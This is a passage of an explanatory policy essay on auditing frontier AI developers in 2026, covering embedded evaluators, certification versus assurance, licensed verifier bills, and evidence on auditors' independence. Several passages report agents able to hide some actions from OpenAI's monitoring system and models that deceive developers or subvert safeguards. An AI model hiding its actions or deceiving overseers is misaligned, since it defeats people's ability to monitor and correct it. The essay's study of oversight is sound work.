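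Anthropic's first partner is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". The evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how staff build and release them, and talk to employees. They will test the models and their safeguards, and may check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic will add other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers.

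Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The terms of publication are the least settled. Anthropic wrote that the evaluators can report incidents and inform the public, but that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

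OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers saw internal code and documents and had access to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide some of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

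On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which it also counts towards its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment's needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

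Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that anyone watching could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo may see relevant code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Infobae reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News.

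METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It may sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitoring logs, and it sets its own priorities within the run. In an October proposal on assessing unreleased models, METR said that outside experts would ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

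Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce can see selected models, the tests and their results, and supporting safety documents, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan another eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

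Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but an accountant would probably call the work consulting rather than assurance.

METR takes no money from AI companies, by its own account. It is less clear who pays the other three.

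Apollo has the most detailed terms on publication. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules closely resemble how accountants treat written representations and missing evidence. OpenAI can still keep a good deal from the public, but readers should be able to see roughly where the evidence was incomplete.

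The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate, given the promise, and nobody had a good answer. Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, according to TecnoAndroid. thezvi adds that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The last gap seems the most serious, because the whole-company audit that Brundage and his co-authors want is largely about such questions. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

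### Feasibility, cost and secrecy

Of the two highest levels on the scale, Brundage and colleagues call level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible with the methods available in January 2026. The main obstacle is that auditors at these levels have to know that nothing important is missing from what they see, and even a small act can be important, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues propose to begin with human methods, such as embedded auditors and rewards for whistleblowers, and to develop technical ones alongside. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but such proofs still require too much computation for practical use at scale.

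Cost is a weaker objection. Even for the smallest developer subject to the Illinois audit requirement, a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year, far more than the estimate for even a level 4 audit. The figures aren't directly comparable, because much of that investment may go toward building capacity for several developers, but money doesn't look like the main constraint. Qualified people are probably scarcer. The summer review at OpenAI had two researchers, and Apollo is sending six.

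The risk to secrets is more serious. Reuters found in October that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries routinely share sensitive information. In a merger, for example, a small "clean team" sees the confidential files and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on company premises after background checks, and each could see only part of the most sensitive material. METR and Redwood's escorted visits suggest that such precautions are practical, but the visits came with tight limits on publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, so outsiders had to take much of the review on trust.

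Level 1 audits were possible in January 2026, as Brundage and colleagues said, but level 2 is running at least several months late. They expected it to be ready by the middle of the year if developers invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. By late November, OpenAI's agreements contained several elements of level 2, including months of work by Apollo and access to training records, but not a general examination of how the company makes decisions. Anthropic had acknowledged in September that there were no standards for access or reporting.

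Level 3 now looks very unlikely by early 2027. Anthropic's promise of employee-like access comes closest, since it would let evaluators follow decisions as people make them. However, level 3 requires that someone other than the company pay the auditors, and Anthropic pays Accenture. OpenAI's plans for early 2027 include another eight-week assessment, which is far short of a multiyear engagement with authority to examine anything. The date for level 4 depends partly on secure computing tools that researchers had tried only on small systems outside normal use as of January 2026. The forecasts for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and the first commitment on the scale of Anthropic and Accenture's came eight months later.

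## The view that licensed bodies should certify AI systems, and how certification differs from assurance

Even the most thorough audit produces a report that somebody has to interpret. A hospital choosing between AI products might prefer a simple certificate from an expert body, based on requirements that the developer didn't write. Some researchers and legislators want governments to license private bodies to certify AI systems in this way, to address the problem of companies writing weak frameworks for themselves.

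### The steps of certification

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification roughly as a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation has demonstrably met specified requirements. The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, includes a definite requirement of this kind. Testers drop a helmet with a dummy head inside it, and the head's acceleration may not exceed 250 times that of gravity.

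The certifier chooses which helmets to test, drops them and records the readings. Someone who took no part in the testing then reviews whether the tests were suitable and the results complete. Based on that review, the certifier decides whether the helmet has met the requirement and, if it has, issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC 17000 calls this statement an attestation, but accountants use the same word for a kind of engagement.

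After issuing the certificate, the certifier may also repeat some of the checks, which is called surveillance. For example, it may test helmets from later production runs. If a later batch fails, the certifier can suspend the certificate while the manufacturer fixes the problem, or withdraw it.

A certifier could take a chatbot through the same steps. The requirement might be that its filters block at least 480 of 500 agreed requests for help with weapons, and the certifier could repeat the test after every update. That threshold would be much harder to justify than the impact limit for a helmet. Engineers have studied what impacts do to human heads, so a buyer has some reason to think that a helmet that meets the limit offers protection. There is little comparable evidence that a chatbot that blocks 480 of the requests will also stop a determined attacker.

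### How a certificate differs from an assurance report

A certificate shows only that a product passed. If the limit in a drop test is 250, helmets that score 120 and 249 get the same certificate, and a helmet that scores 251 gets none. An auditor can instead give a qualified opinion that describes how serious the exception is.

A careful certifier allows for uncertainty before it decides. If its instruments could be wrong by 10 units, it might pass only helmets that score 240 or less, but the buyer doesn't see that adjustment. An auditor tells the reader the level of assurance, the work behind it and any gaps in the evidence. Assurance suits AI better at present, because the uncertainty is large and readers need to know about it.

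An assurance report is about the past, whereas a certificate normally remains valid until it expires or the certifier withdraws it, so a buyer can rely on it today. This is an advantage only if the certifier's surveillance is frequent enough to keep up with changes to the product. A yearly visit may be enough for a helmet factory, but it is too infrequent for a model that changes every month.

Readers probably infer more from a certificate than the certifier meant. A helmet's certificate covers particular impacts under test conditions, but most buyers will take it to mean the helmet is safe. People misread assurance reports too, but anyone who opens one can at least find its scope and limitations.

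### What four existing documents cover

Companies can already show their customers several documents that look like evidence of AI safety.

| Document | What the issuer examines | Result | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's management system for AI | Certificate from a certification body | Three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | An accountant's opinion and supporting detail | Covers one date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) |
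| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the company's controls over it | Certificate against the AIUC-1 standard | One year, with new technical tests at least every quarter |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | The provider's declaration of conformity, with a certificate if an outside body took part | Until a substantial modification; an outside body's certificate also expires |

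To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and review its own performance. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know. An accreditation body can check that a certifier is competent and impartial. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai leads. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody at Anthropic is responsible for managing AI risks, but not that Anthropic's models are safe. The standard lets each company decide how much risk to accept and sets no limit on what a model may do.

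A SOC 2 report is an assurance report that an accountant prepares under American attestation standards, although companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The report has no pass mark, so a company whose accountant gave an adverse opinion could still truthfully claim to have one. A customer therefore has to read the opinion and, in a Type 2 report, the exceptions the accountant found. A report covering the servers that hold a frontier developer's model weights would be evidence about the risk of theft, but it would normally contain nothing about how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

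AIUC-1 comes closest to a safety certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, created the standard in 2025 for agents that businesses deploy, such as those that handle customer complaints. Testers attack the agent itself and look for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. They retest it every quarter, which suits a product that changes often. A pass is direct evidence about how the agent behaves under those tests, but much weaker evidence about the underlying model. A complaints agent may pass because the business gave it a narrow job and few tools, while the same model could be dangerous when others use it.

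The EU AI Act will require conformity assessments for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has to show, among other things, that the system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment covers safety only for the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Under ISO/IEC 17000, that isn't certification, because no third party takes part. The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable ones have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they don't go through a conformity assessment for the model. Anyone who wants a safety certificate for a frontier model would therefore have to create one.

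### The case for licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that legislatures and government agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn the public's demands into technical rules for AI. They also argue that self-regulation puts experts in charge without making them accountable to the public. They propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would be legally required to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods.

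Self-driving cars are the strongest case for certification by licensed bodies. A government could set a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles and let the licensed bodies work out which tests and design rules would keep cars below it. Officials wouldn't need to understand the software, because they could count the injuries and revoke the licence of any body whose certified cars exceeded the limit.

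Fathom, a non-profit, has since developed a voluntary version for AI. Under the model described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to verify whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to earn a "trusted signal" and more legal clarity. Fathom has worked on the model for two years, so it is not a neutral judge of its merits. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop on IVOs in Paris in February 2026, where Hadfield gave the opening address.

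Certification by licensed bodies would be a good answer to the problem of weak frameworks. If a developer promised two days of red-teaming and delivered them, a licensed verifier would still ask whether two days were enough. The verifier would also have a continuing relationship with the developer and could withdraw its approval if the model changed.

The legal protection gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A developer that invites verifiers in has to pay them, show them confidential information and risk an embarrassing result. Developers would be more willing to do this if certification made lawsuits easier to defend, and losing the certificate would then be a penalty. However, people injured by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had made a mistake.

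### What California and Virginia enacted

California considered almost exactly this bargain. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions. In the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications and decertify any that fell short. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

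Legislators then removed both the certificates and the presumption. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, still allowed auditors to assess models against an "advanced safety standard" and would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI, but legislators removed those provisions too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO is an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.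 It should also follow existing audit and assurance standards where practicable.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The agency must state prominently that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system. An IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to report which models it assessed or what it found.

Developers keep a little of the legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could use the audit to show that it had been careful. The injured person could also use it, for example if the auditor found a weakness that the developer ignored.

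AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates auditors more strictly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" after January 1, 2029 must first join a state register. The term means an audit of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. California doesn't require frontier developers to have such audits, but the definition doesn't seem to exclude voluntary ones. A group that audits whether a developer follows the safety framework California requires it to publish may therefore have to register.

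Under AB 1405, registered auditors must report the scope of their work, their results and supporting evidence, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. They must also disclose anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. Certificates usually leave out these details. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting rules by covering the required subjects and following their own professional standards. The bill is therefore much closer to the accountants' approach than to certification, and registration isn't a state endorsement of the auditor.

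Virginia's SB 384 shrank in a similar way. The original bill would have had a state agency license IVOs (VPAP, 2026), but the version Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April orders a feasibility study instead. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the first state legislation to advance the IVO model and reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0 for the measure and its companion bill. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gives a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report, and requires it to consider, among other things, whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" for levels of risk are available. Legislators were right to ask this before creating a licence, since a licensed verifier can do little without such metrics.

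### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Obernolte's office, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

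The FRONTIER Act followed in July and turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks, in terms very close to those of Illinois's SB 315. Only the very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which were the source of the danger to Hugging Face.

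The IVO would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was fixing any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered the fixes adequate. If the IVO determined that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use.

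This is much faster than the surveillance behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it gives the government something stronger than withdrawing a certificate. But the IVO would write a report on the scope, methods, limitations and weaknesses it found, much as an auditor would, instead of issuing a certificate for the model. The FRONTIER Act therefore combines the continuing supervision of certification with the form of an assurance report, which is probably better for AI than either alone.

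The bill's verification scheme gives its main legal protection to the IVO, whereas California's 2025 proposal protected the developer. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO except over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work because a single claim could bankrupt them, but the immunity also removes a reason to be careful. An IVO could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

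Neither proposal was close to becoming law in the autumn. The discussion draft remained a draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 10, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled.

### What a certifier could measure today

Supporters of IVOs have to say what would serve as the equivalent of the helmet limit. The laws and bills suggest they think legislators shouldn't specify it, because models change too fast, and that each IVO should propose its own tests and improve them. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants would also have to explain how their methods would keep up with new models, and the government would revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete. In theory, competition would then reward the best tests, although it could also reward the most lenient certifiers.

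Private bodies can find the right measure before governments do. The Snell Memorial Foundation, a private American organisation, published its first crash helmet standard in 1959, fifteen years before a federal standard for motorcycle helmets took effect. However, the people writing the helmet standards could learn which helmets worked from the many crashes that riders and racing drivers had, and nobody wants to learn about AI catastrophes from repeated experience.

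Some requirements are definite enough to check now. A certifier could require that no employee can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval, and have testers try to get around the rule. It could require a model's filters to block at least 480 of 500 agreed weapons requests. It could run an agent a thousand times in a standard test environment and fail it if it ever reached the open internet. A draft ISO/IEC specification, DTS 42119-3, gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems through evaluation, simulation and formal methods. Guidance like this could help certifiers test in similar ways, but someone would still have to decide what result was good enough.

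A developer could meet all of these requirements for particular defences and still be dangerous in some other way. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set outcomes, and the FRONTIER Act does contain one, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control. The safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, considering the probability and size of each.

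Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion in damage. On a simple reading of the definition, the risk is acceptable if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 1%. One IVO might estimate the chance at 0.5% and approve the safeguards, while another might estimate it at 2% and reject them. No test available today could show which was right. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $100 billion a year, a yearly chance of just under 10% would be acceptable, but most people would probably not accept that risk.

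This is a serious problem for the IVO model, which was supposed to spare the government from needing technical expertise. Officials can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting injuries, but an IVO that regulates catastrophic risk could go years without a catastrophe even if its methods were useless. The FRONTIER Act instead requires an official to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before issuing a licence. The official could consult panels of experts, but would still need much of the knowledge that governments are said to lack.

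Supporters could reply that smaller incidents provide some of the missing data. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The government could set a limit on such incidents and judge IVOs by whether the developers they assess stay within it. This seems the most promising outcome measure, but it would penalise companies that look hard for problems and reward those that don't, unless the verifiers could also check how many incidents went unnoticed. For now, a certifier could responsibly certify specific defences for a short period, provided it named them on the certificate and didn't call the model safe.

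## The view that audits will reassure falsely, and the evidence on auditors' independence

Even a narrow certificate is worth little if the auditor softened its findings to keep a client. Under the Illinois law, the White House Accord and the main proposals for licensed verifiers, developers can generally choose their own auditors. Critics expect these auditors to write favourable reports whether or not the models are dangerous, leading people to trust systems they had good reason to worry about.

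Keller Scholl's opinion article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (Transformer, July 2026) argues mainly that incentives will always lead a marketplace of AI auditors to put speed and cost ahead of safety. Scholl is an independent policy analyst who wrote his doctorate at RAND on the economics of AI. He was answering Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, who had argued that licensed verifiers (IVOs) could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl doubts this because vaccines have become a political issue even though the facts show they are safe.

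Suppose a developer can choose between two licensed IVOs. One wants three months and the training logs, while the other needs only three weeks and asks for less. The developer has a launch date, so it hires the quicker one. The stricter IVO can lower its demands or keep losing clients, and before long both do the least that the government's rules allow. Hadfield and Clark would have let a private regulator penalise a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl points out that Fathom's plan lacks even this power, so an IVO could punish a developer only by dropping it and losing the income.

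Scholl thinks that some AI customers would prefer a lenient IVO, because they would get more attractive products and other people would bear much of the risk. On this view, their incentives differ from those of someone buying a building, who wants it to meet the fire code.

The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, but Scholl expects penalties to come too late and be too small. The problem is worse because catastrophes are rare. Suppose an IVO is worth $50 million and would lose a $1 million yearly fee by being strict with one developer. If it is lenient, there is a 1% chance each year that a catastrophe will expose it and destroy the firm. The expected cost of leniency is then $500,000 a year, half the fee. Many evaluators care about more than money, and several are non-profits that exist to reduce the risks of AI, but developers in this market would still give the most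 work to the evaluators that cared least about safety.

### Rating agencies, Arthur Andersen and FTX

Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid the agencies to rate the packages. By his account, if an agency's analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give undeserved top ratings would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened any firm's survival.

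There is some evidence that money affected credit ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise two studies from 2011 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged packages of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did.

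As with a rating agency, the government would license an IVO, the company it judged would pay it, and other people would suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. A frontier developer would find it harder to shop around quietly than banks did, because banks had many packages of loans to sell, and journalists would probably notice if a developer kept changing auditors. But a reader who commented on Scholl's article observed that the agencies could read every loan, while an IVO sees only part of what goes on in a model. A lenient AI auditor could therefore avoid collecting damaging evidence, which would be harder to prove afterwards than that a rating agency had ignored evidence it held.

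Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. An AI evaluator that does other business with the developer is in much the same position. However, Andersen's case doesn't show that penalties for auditors are too small, because its clients abandoned it and the firm collapsed. Scholl replies that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, for fear of leaving too few. Competent AI evaluators are even scarcer, so a regulator might be just as reluctant to revoke an IVO's licence.

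According to Scholl, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000. That is less than Brundage and colleagues estimate a single level 2 audit would cost. Like a frontier developer, FTX was a fast-growing business of a new kind, so its auditors had few comparisons to work from. But its collapse exposed the audits to scrutiny that an AI auditor might not face for years. AI auditors might also face weaker penalties, since the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits after a catastrophe.

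Scholl chose these cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often auditors mislead people when their clients choose and pay them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues measured how often this happened in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year, who visited three times, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

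The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants, and randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept the old system, and near the end the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those too.

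Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

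About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). This average change is fairly small, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

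Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and without assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency.

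They warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. Many proposals for AI rely on safeguards similar to certification, rotation and the threat of decertification, so the most worrying result for AI is that these didn't prevent false reports while plants chose and paid their auditors. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. The engineers could roughly check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second team could check a developer's release records, or a filter's performance on 500 agreed requests, in the same way, but not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Gujarat's regulator could also disconnect a plant's electricity, while the White House Accord gives nobody comparable power over a developer.

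### Signs of dependence in 2026

Nobody appears to have caught an AI evaluator inventing results as Gujarat's auditors did. The evidence from 2026 concerns less obvious ways a developer can influence an evaluator, such as limiting its time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

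The evaluators are small but growing quickly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, up from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report. Freedman himself told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers happy. He and Scholl both see a danger in an unregulated market, but they disagree about whether a government licence would remove it.

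On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluators. Under the letter's minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds. These conditions would allow a fixed fee from the developer, so they are weaker than the Gujarat reform.

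Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Because the two companies already run a joint business group, Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition on other business. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, sets a different test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could pass this test and still have a valuable business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

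A developer can also influence an evaluator by controlling what the evaluator publishes. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

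### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

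KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the other two's own accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

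OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's October 9 statement, in which research leaders wrote that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company did not describe the conduct, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

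Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said in its statement that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The dismissals could weaken audits even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Auditors get much of their evidence by talking to staff, and employees who don't know which conversations could cost them their jobs will say less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi regards good rules on this as an important early test of the company. He sympathises with the researchers, but their request is reasonable on either side's account, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

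### Paying, choosing and inspecting the auditors

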